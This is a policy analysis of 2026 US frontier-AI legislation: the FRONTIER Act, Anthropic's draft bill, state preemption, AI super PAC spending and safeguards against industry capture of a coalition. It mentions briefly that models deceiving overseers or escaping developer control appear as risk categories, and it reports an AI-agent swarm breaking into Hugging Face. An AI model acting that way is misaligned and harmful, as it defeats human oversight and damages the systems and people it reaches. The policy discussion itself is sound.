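The sponsors moved towards their critics' position on preemption. The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers only in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. However, those areas are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws, which Trahan's office named as targets. The bill also restored deception by a model to the list of reportable incidents, but it limited continuing assessment to very large developers, and its summary lists no whistleblower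 protections, though the June draft included them.

It is hard to say whether the critics caused these changes, because Obernolte and Trahan had called their draft the start of a conversation and presumably expected to revise it anyway. They introduced a bill despite the dispute, although Leicht had feared that such disputes might prevent that.

### Anthropic drafts its own bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing lawmakers a draft bill. The bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish findings and undergo regular review by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind specified in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

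Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it foresaw an imminent disaster, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which carries Reuters' account of a Politico report.

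Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done. He also considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The thresholds can't explain much of that difference, because the FRONTIER Act uses almost the same ones. Its list of dangers is broader, though, and includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as crimes such as extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The procedure probably matters more. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model keeps running until a judge agrees. A judge may take only a day or two, but even that delay could matter because the power is meant for imminent disasters.

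| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who put it forward | Obernolte and Trahan | Obernolte, Trahan and four others | Anthropic |
| Who checks developers | Licensed auditors, every six months | Annual auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the very largest | Registered evaluators, periodically |
| How the government could stop a model | Attorneys general could seek injunctions for violations | Commerce could order it | A judge could order it at Commerce's request |
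| What states would lose | Laws on model development, for three years | New obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Some laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator who wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness because each developer would hire its own verifier. It offers more protection, though, since the government would license verifiers and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether they were independent of the industry. A licence usually has to be earned and can be withdrawn, while registration may involve little more than joining a list.

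Anthropic had a particular reason to want a judge involved. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February, and in June the federal government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. After that, it might reasonably fear that officials would use a safety power to punish it. The draft would protect Anthropic from a repeat and every other developer from an arbitrary order. USCAP's companies similarly wanted predictable duties in place of the EPA's broad authority.

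Anthropic wrote in June that without "a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Its draft fits that position only if it counts as a strong law, and Bullock's comparison gives some reason to doubt that it does. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has come near the draft's thresholds. A power to stop models only at that level would therefore have done nothing about the break-ins that alarmed Congress in 2026. In practice, the draft would act mostly through its testing and reporting duties, which are much like those California already had.

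Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have had the power to refuse the draft, whereas environmental groups in USCAP could. The draft is therefore weaker evidence of what safety groups would accept, though rather good evidence of what a relatively willing developer would accept.

### Should safety groups have taken the trade?

By September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders with their minimum terms. They wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and a federal law that let states go further.

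The signatories ranged from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund to Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, but no AI developer signed. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's frontier AI law, signed as an individual.

The first demand, that government set the safety standard, would change more than the dispute over preemption might suggest. Under SB 53, a company can write a modest safety plan and comply with it. If the government set the standard, the company would have to meet it or stop. The FRONTIER Act falls in between because officials would set minimum requirements for the plans, but developers would still write them. Officials, however, know less about the models than the companies do and may write rules that are out of date within a year. The Carnegie report defends SB 53 partly because it would generate the evidence needed to write better rules.

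Leicht published his case for trading some months before the letter. He thinks the main safety groups are betting that the deal on offer will keep improving as public concern grows, so they try to defeat early deals quickly. In his view, they have also bet on a very broad alliance against preemption, including child-safety groups, unions and populists, most of whom would never give up state laws in exchange for rules on frontier models.

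He doesn't consider either bet unreasonable, and he concedes that the Trahan-Obernolte draft was never likely to pass. But a bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate will need politicians who care about catastrophic risk and disagree with the alliance on copyright or labour. He worries that they may see what happened to Trahan and decide to stay out of AI policy.

Leicht wants donors to fund many separate groups that disagree with one another, so that a Republican hawk and a left-wing populist can each find an ally on AI safety. He plays down the risk that, if ten safety groups each endorse a different deal, a company can negotiate with the most lenient and present the result as the safety movement's view. A broad alliance is slow and imprecise, but it is hard for a company to divide.

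Judging a trade by its safety provisions alone also ignores its effect on alliances. ARI's allies had helped it defeat the ten-year moratorium. If it had accepted preemption in exchange for audits, it might have got the audits but lost the allies it needed to defend them. Leicht would probably answer that an alliance that can only block things is not worth preserving no matter what ARI gives up for it. Both points seem right to me, and the choice depends on whether a good bill is close to passing. In June 2026 none was, so ARI gave up little by refusing. The attack on Trahan is harder to defend, because ARI could have refused the draft without treating her as an enemy.

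### What the political money bought

Meanwhile, developers and their executives were funding the election campaigns of people who would vote on these bills. Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they act independently of candidates. The two dominant networks were Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, and Public First, launched some months later. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrode state laws, while Public First wanted stronger safeguards.

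The spending and results in the table come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV Profit. The donations come from that report, from Stan's (2026) *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and from Sledge's (2026) *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
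| Prominent donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, $25 million | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, $1 million; Anthropic, millions to a linked nonprofit |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| New York's 12th district | About $8 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

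Leading the Future's higher success rate proves little, because it spent much of its money in safe seats. It also backed candidates who did not share its views. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

The networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future wanted to punish him, and he lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and favoured regulation. The group's money may not have decided the result, since Leicht says that Lasher was the presumptive nominee from the start. Bores thought that the spending had helped to raise the issue of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

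Leicht concluded from the race that when one network backs a candidate, the other has a reason to stop that candidate, so politicians learn that it is safer to say nothing about AI. The November elections went against this prediction. Dozens of Democrats won after running on anti-tech platforms, and in an NBC exit poll two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Both networks largely stayed out of contested general elections. The biggest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican who lost in a heavily Republican state.

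Public First, a network with significant backing from Anthropic, helped elect Wiener to the House. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the network gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. Wiener wrote SB 53, which regulates Anthropic, before this money arrived, so it did not buy that law. It could still make him more inclined to listen to the company in Congress, where he may write another law that regulates it.

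### Has any developer hedged?

Among AI developers, OpenAI looks most like the oil companies in USCAP, whose own trade association fought the climate bill. OpenAI had backed state bills, and Sam Altman had published a plan for regulation. But the company's president gave $25 million to a network that wanted to override state laws and spent heavily to defeat a legislator who had written one.

But the $25 million was Brockman's own money, given with his wife, and no filing in these accounts shows a gift from OpenAI itself. Shell decided as a company to pay the American Petroleum Institute, and its shareholders bore the cost, whereas OpenAI's board did not have to approve Brockman's donation. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that he cancelled a second $25 million. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

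A legislator may not care much about the distinction. Brockman's influence and much of his wealth come from OpenAI, and as an owner he would benefit from lighter regulation. A senator who heard OpenAI ask for rules in a hearing, then saw its president fund attacks on someone who wrote such rules, could fairly wonder which reflected the company's real position.

The two positions may also conflict less sharply than those of the oil companies. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework, and a developer can sincerely prefer one federal law to several state ones. The conflict is over how strict the federal law should be. Bores's law covers much the same ground as the FRONTIER Act, so a campaign to end his career is hard to reconcile with seeking a federal version.

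Anthropic gave company money to the side that wanted stricter rules. Sledge reports that Anthropic told the nonprofit linked to Public First not to spend the company's millions on elections. The condition keeps Anthropic's name off the campaign advertisements but may have little practical effect. Suppose a network has $10 million in unrestricted money and plans to spend $4 million on policy work and $6 million on elections. If a company gives it $4 million for policy work, the network can put all its original $10 million into elections.

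Anthropic's giving is also awkward because ARI, which Leicht describes as connected to Public First, campaigned against preemption, while Anthropic's own bill would override some state laws. Both ARI and Anthropic want binding rules, so this isn't hedging in the usual sense. The difference may even be a mild sign of ARI's independence, since ARI asked the Senate, a month before Anthropic's draft became public, not to let AI companies set the rules. However, these reports don't show how much of Anthropic's money, if any, reached ARI.

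In 2025 Meta used company money to oppose state rules, setting up its own super PACs to support state candidates friendly to the industry. But Meta had not been campaigning for binding rules on frontier models, so this looks more like ordinary opposition than hedging.

Company gifts don't always appear in election filings. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). A developer that wanted to back both sides without disclosing it could give there. There's no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic did, and there is no clear known case of a frontier developer campaigning for a binding law while using company money to fund the law's opponents.

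### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January 2027. More than two dozen House members have joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting and a government power to halt catastrophically risky models. Its members give up less by supporting these measures than a developer would, but their support shows that business allies can come from outside the regulated industry.

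Trahan has substantially changed her June draft. On 19 November she published a summary of a new FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him.

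ARI's first bet, that public opinion would improve its position, has been right so far. In June the offer was a freeze on all state laws about model development. In July the freeze covered only three subjects, and by November it covered only state laws weaker than the federal one. The election result probably explains more of that last change than ARI's advertisements do.

An improved bill would still be hard to pass. If every Democrat in the new Senate supports it, it needs four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. The Trump administration has opposed binding safety mandates, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) warns that many AI proposals may not pass before the 2028 elections. Losing Obernolte would make each of those Republican votes harder to find, which is the drawback Leicht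 had in mind.

The new terms also give developers much less reason to help. For example, a company that must report incidents to New York within 72 hours would have a single, longer deadline if federal law replaced the state rule with a 15-day one. If the federal law only set a minimum, the company would still have to meet New York's deadline and would also answer to another regulator. It might accept this to avoid something worse, such as liability for the harm its models cause, but it is unlikely to spend money campaigning for it.

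At a panel on 1 December, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, suggested a way round this. He wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them in national law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). With a 72-hour federal deadline, for example, New Yorkers would lose nothing and companies would have one rule to follow. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told the same panel that the industry wanted a harmonised national approach, not preemption for its own sake. The two are close enough to negotiate over duties that states have already written, but they would still disagree about duties nobody has thought of yet. Fiefia, another panelist, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and objected to freezing state law even temporarily.

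## Which differences between climate and AI change the lesson, and what rules would guard against capture?

USCAP's 26 companies came from all over the economy, while a similar coalition for AI would depend on about half a dozen frontier developers. A group that small would be easier to assemble, but it would bring fewer votes and want different things in return.

### A few developers instead of a whole economy

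There are so few AI developers that organisers could hope to recruit nearly all of them, which USCAP could never have done with American polluters. Each member would also have more power to hold up a deal. USCAP lost roughly a tenth of its companies when ConocoPhillips, BP America and Caterpillar withdrew, whereas an AI coalition that lost three developers might have only two or three left.

Full membership is also risky because a voluntary promise from nearly the whole industry, like the White House accord, can weaken demand for a law.

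Developers probably have less to offer an undecided senator than USCAP's companies had. A utility has power plants and customers in the senator's state, whereas frontier developers employ most of their staff in a few cities. Their data centres are more spread out but need few permanent workers. A developer's endorsement mainly helps answer the claim that a rule is unworkable or would wreck the industry.

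The biggest difference may be what Congress can trade. The climate bill's sponsors had allowances to give away, worth about $94 billion in 2016 alone, and could divide them among utilities, refiners and manufacturers. An overly generous share wasted public money but left the cap in place. AI developers mostly want relief from state laws, protection from lawsuits, longer deadlines or a softer standard, and each of these directly weakens the protection the law is supposed to provide. Congress could offer to pay for safety testing, but companies this rich would not give up much for that.

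### Companies hold most of the evidence

Environmental groups could check most of what a utility told them. Anyone who knew how much coal a plant burned could estimate its emissions, and the Congressional Budget Office published its own forecast of allowance prices. By contrast, an AI developer often has the only full record of how a model behaved in training and testing.

Nine of the 17 policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named control of information as an important way for AI companies to influence policy. For example, OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models. A former congressional staffer thought companies preferred to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics, where "it feels like you're just losing".

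Some expertise exists outside the companies. A swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, in July 2026, and OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research to help analyse the attack. Redwood had received a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving the previous November, according to Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. But Redwood needed OpenAI's cooperation to see the records. A nonprofit that negotiates with a developer while depending on it for access has a reason to soften its criticism, so a coalition should make access a condition of the company's membership.

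### Customers and other industries

The coalition need not be limited to developers. A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that capture could mean shifting duties from developers of general-purpose models to deployers, the businesses that build those models into their own services. A bank or hospital would then be responsible for flaws it could neither see nor fix, so it has a financial reason to want developers to bear those duties. Insurers have a similar interest, since they can't price a policy without data on how often models fail.

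Banks and hospitals also operate in nearly every congressional district, so they could supply some of the local influence that developers lack. The Pew council had similar members, including Whirlpool and Boeing.

However, these businesses would bring their own priorities. A hospital will worry more about a model that misreads a scan than about one that helps someone build a biological weapon, and it may give up rules on weapons to get rules on medical errors. Customers also want new models quickly and cheaply. Some of the largest customers are hardly independent of the developers, because Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic.

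### What antitrust law allows

Competitors who meet to discuss safety have to avoid making agreements that break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal "per se", which means the companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

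Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies this to a proposal for coordinated pauses. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop work on it, and rivals would stop work on similar models until they had adequate safeguards. The legal risk depends on how the pause comes about:

- If each developer decides alone, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk.
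- If the developers sign a contract to pause, a court could well treat it as an illegal limit on output.
- If each developer signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause when anyone's model fails, the result may still work like a joint limit. An independent auditor and objective tests would give the developers a better case for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

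A developer that fears a race therefore has an honest reason to want legislation, because Congress can require steps that would be legally risky for companies to agree on among themselves. Developers can also lobby for such a law together. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, American courts have long held that jointly petitioning the government does not violate the Sherman Act, even when the petitioners hope to hurt a rival.

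That protection doesn't extend to side deals. If members compared planned release dates while drafting a testing deadline, they could give a plaintiff evidence of a separate agreement. The federal government, state attorneys general and private companies can all sue. The convener should therefore have a lawyer present and keep prices and release plans out of the discussion.

Companies can also use antitrust as an excuse. Felstead notes that OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety evaluations on each other's public models in 2025, so antitrust risk evidently does not deter all cooperation. A developer that says its lawyers won't let it share a test result should have to explain why.

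### Who could play Pew's part?

The Pew trusts gave Claussen enough money to recruit companies without charging them. Several AI funders could easily afford the $3.5 million a year that Pew was paying when its support ended, but the richest of them have close ties to developers.

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest US charity by assets. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more. It made about $41 million in grants that year, but its giving has grown quickly since. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the foundation's tax filing, says it had approved $1 billion in grants in the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

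The foundation also controls OpenAI. Under an October 2025 agreement with regulators, its board stayed in charge of the for-profit business (Fortune, 2026). Bret Taylor chairs both boards. He announced the new structure as chair of OpenAI's board, and described the foundation's grants in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) as chair of the foundation's board. Taylor wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation's stake will grow in value as the company succeeds. If a strict law reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.4 billion on its shares, more than all the grants it approved in those eight months.

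Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition of nonprofits that monitors OpenAI, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the OpenAI Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". That may be an unfair description of its grants for health and other causes, but the conflict of interest would be severe if it funded a coalition on AI law. The foundation could reply that its control of OpenAI is an advantage, since it could order the company to accept a rule that other companies resist. In that case, it should join the coalition as the owner of a member company and let someone else pay the convener.

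Coefficient Giving is more like Pew. Most of the $7 billion it has given away came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. It began funding AI safety work before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

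However, Coefficient has personal ties to Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. Anthropic's newly rich staff are also likely to give through Coefficient, which gives Coefficient a reason not to alienate them.

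Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He also said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". Coefficient could support his assurance by publishing any AI shares its major donors hold and how much of its money comes from developers' staff. In an October 2025 post, it conceded that it supplies a large share of AI safety funding and asked other funders to correct its blind spots.

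Donors made rich by AI shares could soon have far more money than Coefficient has ever spent. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer valued the combined pledges at $37.8 billion if Anthropic went public at its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimated that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would generate $370 billion for philanthropy.

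Not all these donors want to protect their old employers. Leicht reports that some favour nationalising the developers, while others want to name them responsible stewards of the technology. But a donor who still owns $10 million of Anthropic stock would lose $2 million if a law cut its value by 20%. A coalition could therefore accept money only from donors who have sold their shares, although those donors may still have friends at the company and share its outlook.

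METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a stricter policy. It told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does accept money from large developers, and the Center for AI Safety has no published policy on gifts from those developers' employees.

Older foundations such as Packard, Ford and MacArthur have weaker ties to AI developers. A pooled fund with no majority donor would also avoid the Pew Center's dependence on a single donor.

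### Rules too heavy or too weak

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that safety advocates will help large developers shut out rivals. It describes a competitive market in which five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, about ten others are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. Companies under that much pressure can gain from regulation that costs smaller rivals more. Sincere safety advocates then provide a moral case for the regulation, as the Baptists did in Yandle's theory, and legislators rely on the big companies' expertise when they write the details.

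R Street explains why a company might want such a rule but gives no case of an AI developer obtaining one. It prefers private governance, in which auditors, insurers and other private bodies compete to offer rules that users trust. This could work when a bad product harms the customers who chose it. It would do much less about a model that helped to cause an epidemic, since most of the victims would never have chosen the model or its auditor. R Street also cites credit-rating agencies as private bodies that provide reliable signals, but before the 2008 financial crisis they were paid by the issuers they rated and gave top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed.

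Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in January and February 2024 feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, but most did not think that industry had already captured American policy. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and grantmakers. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose models.

Only three interviewees discussed the use of AI rules against competitors, and two of them played it down. One said developers had not yet made their products commercially successful enough to seek such protection. The other thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars.

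The experts were more worried about quieter kinds of influence. They named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, such as when a company persuades officials to treat its voluntary policy as the starting point for a law. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews and influence over academics in 10. The sample was small and not random, so these numbers show what informed outsiders feared but don't measure how often it happened.

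Several things have changed since early 2024:

- AI developers now have a lucrative market to protect, which weakens one of the reasons for dismissing R Street's fear.
- No government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was then enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, whereas California can now fine developers.
- Only four experts considered donations an important channel of influence, but the two main political networks spent more than $110 million on the 2026 midterms.
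- No expert thought that companies were trying to shape the institutions that would regulate them. Three developers are now designing a body that would certify auditors.

An expert at an American think tank predicted that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by industry. That has held up rather well, as people who assessed California's law have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

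Whether R Street's fear applies to a rule depends largely on which companies the rule covers. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual audit only from companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. If each audit cost $5 million, three would cost at most 1.5% of that spending, which would hardly keep anyone out. The same audit would take a quarter of the annual budget of a start-up that spends $20 million a year.

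A single law could both burden newcomers and require nothing new of the companies with the most powerful models. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into regulation, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. A coalition should therefore check whether each duty would make the largest developers do something they don't already do, and whether smaller companies could afford to comply.

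### A test for whether a coalition helps

A simple way to judge a coalition is to multiply a law's chance of passing by the law's strength. The coalition helps if its involvement raises the result.

Suppose a strong AI law, with a strength of 1.0, has a 20% chance of passing without the companies. Its expected value is 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20. If the companies join, raise the chance to 40% and bargain the strength down to 0.6, the expected value rises to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the coalition helps slightly. If they bargain the strength down to 0.5, the expected value stays at 0.20 and the coalition makes no difference.

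The same test applies to adding a single member. If one more developer would raise the chance from 40% to 42% but insists on reducing the strength from 0.6 to 0.55, the expected value falls from 0.24 to about 0.23. The coalition would do better without that developer, however prominent it is.

The calculation changes if a weak law now would prevent a stronger one later. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Congress will pass the full-strength law in a few years if it passes nothing now. Passing the weak law would remove that chance, because legislators would consider the problem solved.

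| | Without the companies | With the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Value from a law now | 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| Value from a strong law later, if nothing passes now | 0.8 × 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.24 | 0.6 × 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.18 |
| Total | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The coalition now does slight harm. With these numbers, it helps only if the chance of a strong law later is below 20%.

But people go without protection while they wait for a later law. If the delay halves that law's value, the totals become 0.32 without the companies and 0.33 with them, so the coalition is again marginally better. Congress might also strengthen the weak law. With a 25% chance that it later raises the strength from 0.6 to 1.0, and no discount for delay, the coalition's total rises from 0.42 to 0.46, which beats the 0.44 without the companies. A clause that requires Congress or an agency to revisit the standard could therefore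 be quite valuable.

If a federal law would preempt state laws that already provide protection worth 0.3, the gain from passing it is only its strength minus 0.3. In the original example, the expected gain is then 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 without the companies and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 with them, so a coalition that looked helpful before accounting for preemption is now harmful.

Nobody can estimate these figures precisely, and people inside a coalition will tend to exaggerate how much it improves a law's chances. The organisers of USCAP overestimated how many Republican votes their companies would bring. Funders could guard against this by writing down their estimates before they recruit anyone and asking someone with no stake in the coalition to review them. When small changes in the numbers reverse the answer, as they do here, the terms of the bargain deserve more attention than the list of members.

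### Six rules and what they would cost

The climate record and the AI bodies suggest six rules that would make a bad bargain less likely, though each would also deter some potential members.

**Independent funding.** The convener should not take money from companies or from donors who hold shares in them. Wei and colleagues also recommend independent funding for groups that work on AI policy. This rule should deter few companies, since free membership is attractive. It could keep out some nonprofits that rely on gifts from developers' staff, because they would have to find other funding first.

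**Members should make demanding commitments that cover politics.** A member should have to open its records to the coalition's experts, disclose its political spending and stop funding groups that fight the coalition's bill. If its trade association opposes the bill, the company should dissent publicly or leave, as Duke Energy and Total did with theirs. Wei and colleagues heard that trade associations generally lobby against AI regulation and that larger companies may have more control over them, so a large developer can't easily claim to have no influence over its association.

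This rule would exclude the most companies. It would probably have kept BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips out of USCAP in 2009, and it would exclude Meta today unless Meta stopped funding its own super PACs. OpenAI is a harder case because Greg Brockman gave his own money to Leading the Future. A company can't simply forbid its executives to donate, and California restricts employers' control over their workers' politics. But the coalition could require each company to disclose large political donations by its senior executives and to make a public statement when those donations conflict with its position.

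Every member should defend the agreed bill as a minimum, but nonprofits should remain free to campaign for a stricter one. USCAP allowed a limited version of this by letting each member lobby for its preferred 2020 target within the agreed range. Giving nonprofits more freedom would partly correct the imbalance that Skocpol described between companies and environmental groups. But companies that join mainly to reduce criticism would lose interest, and others would hold back concessions if they expected the nonprofits to ask for more soon afterward.

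The nonprofits should agree on the minimum terms they will accept before they invite any company. One European expert told Wei and colleagues that the period before anyone drafts a law may matter most, because it sets the framing. The September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies could be a starting point, though its demand that states stay free to go further would drive away developers who mainly want a single national rule. The minimum should cover only a few essentials, because a long list would exclude almost everyone, and Health Care for America Now had to drop the public option to get a law at all.

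Someone outside the coalition has to organise voters while the negotiators talk. This campaign needs its own board and its own grant from the beginning, so that the negotiators cannot call it off. Climate funders put too little into this kind of organising. Some developers would refuse to join a coalition whose funder also paid for advertisements against them. The coalition's funder could leave the campaign to a different foundation, and some of those companies would then join.

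The coalition should publish an exit rule that states in advance what gets a member expelled, requires anyone who leaves to give reasons, and commits the coalition to withdrawing its support if the bill falls below the minimum. It should also publish its successive drafts after the vote, so that outsiders can see who conceded what. Outsiders can't tell this from the public record on USCAP, which is why the argument over its concessions remains unsettled. Companies with cautious lawyers would dislike the disclosure, and members might speak less freely. Waiting a year or two to publish the drafts would reduce both problems.

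The table applies these rules to four existing or past bodies. The Pew council and the Frontier Model Forum had no nonprofit members to bind, so the third rule does not apply to them.

| Rule | Pew council | USCAP | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent money | Yes, until 2011 | Partly: members paid dues, but foundations supported some environmental groups | Partly: 47% from philanthropy in 2025 | No: companies pay |
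| Costly commitments that cover politics | No | No: members' trade groups could fight the bill | No | Partly: safety procedures, but no published limits on political spending |
| Nonprofits free to ask for more | Does not apply | Partly: within the 2020 range | Yes | Does not apply |
| Minimum before bargaining | Partly: members later had to support mandatory climate legislation | Partly: a mandatory cap and six broad principles | No | No: its entry conditions don't cover legislation |
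| Outside campaign | Partly: Pew also created the National Environmental Trust | Partly: late, and mostly advertising | No | No |
| Published exit rule | None found | None found | None found | None found |

The scores for the Partnership on AI and the Forum are harsh, because neither group tries to pass laws and so each has less need for a legislative minimum or a campaign. Either group would need much stricter rules if it began to negotiate a bill.

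Funders and nonprofits could adopt three of the six rules on their own: independent money, a minimum agreed in advance and a separate campaign. The other three need the companies' consent, which is hardest to get for the rule on political spending. A developer's response to that rule would reveal more about its intentions than another public endorsement of regulation.
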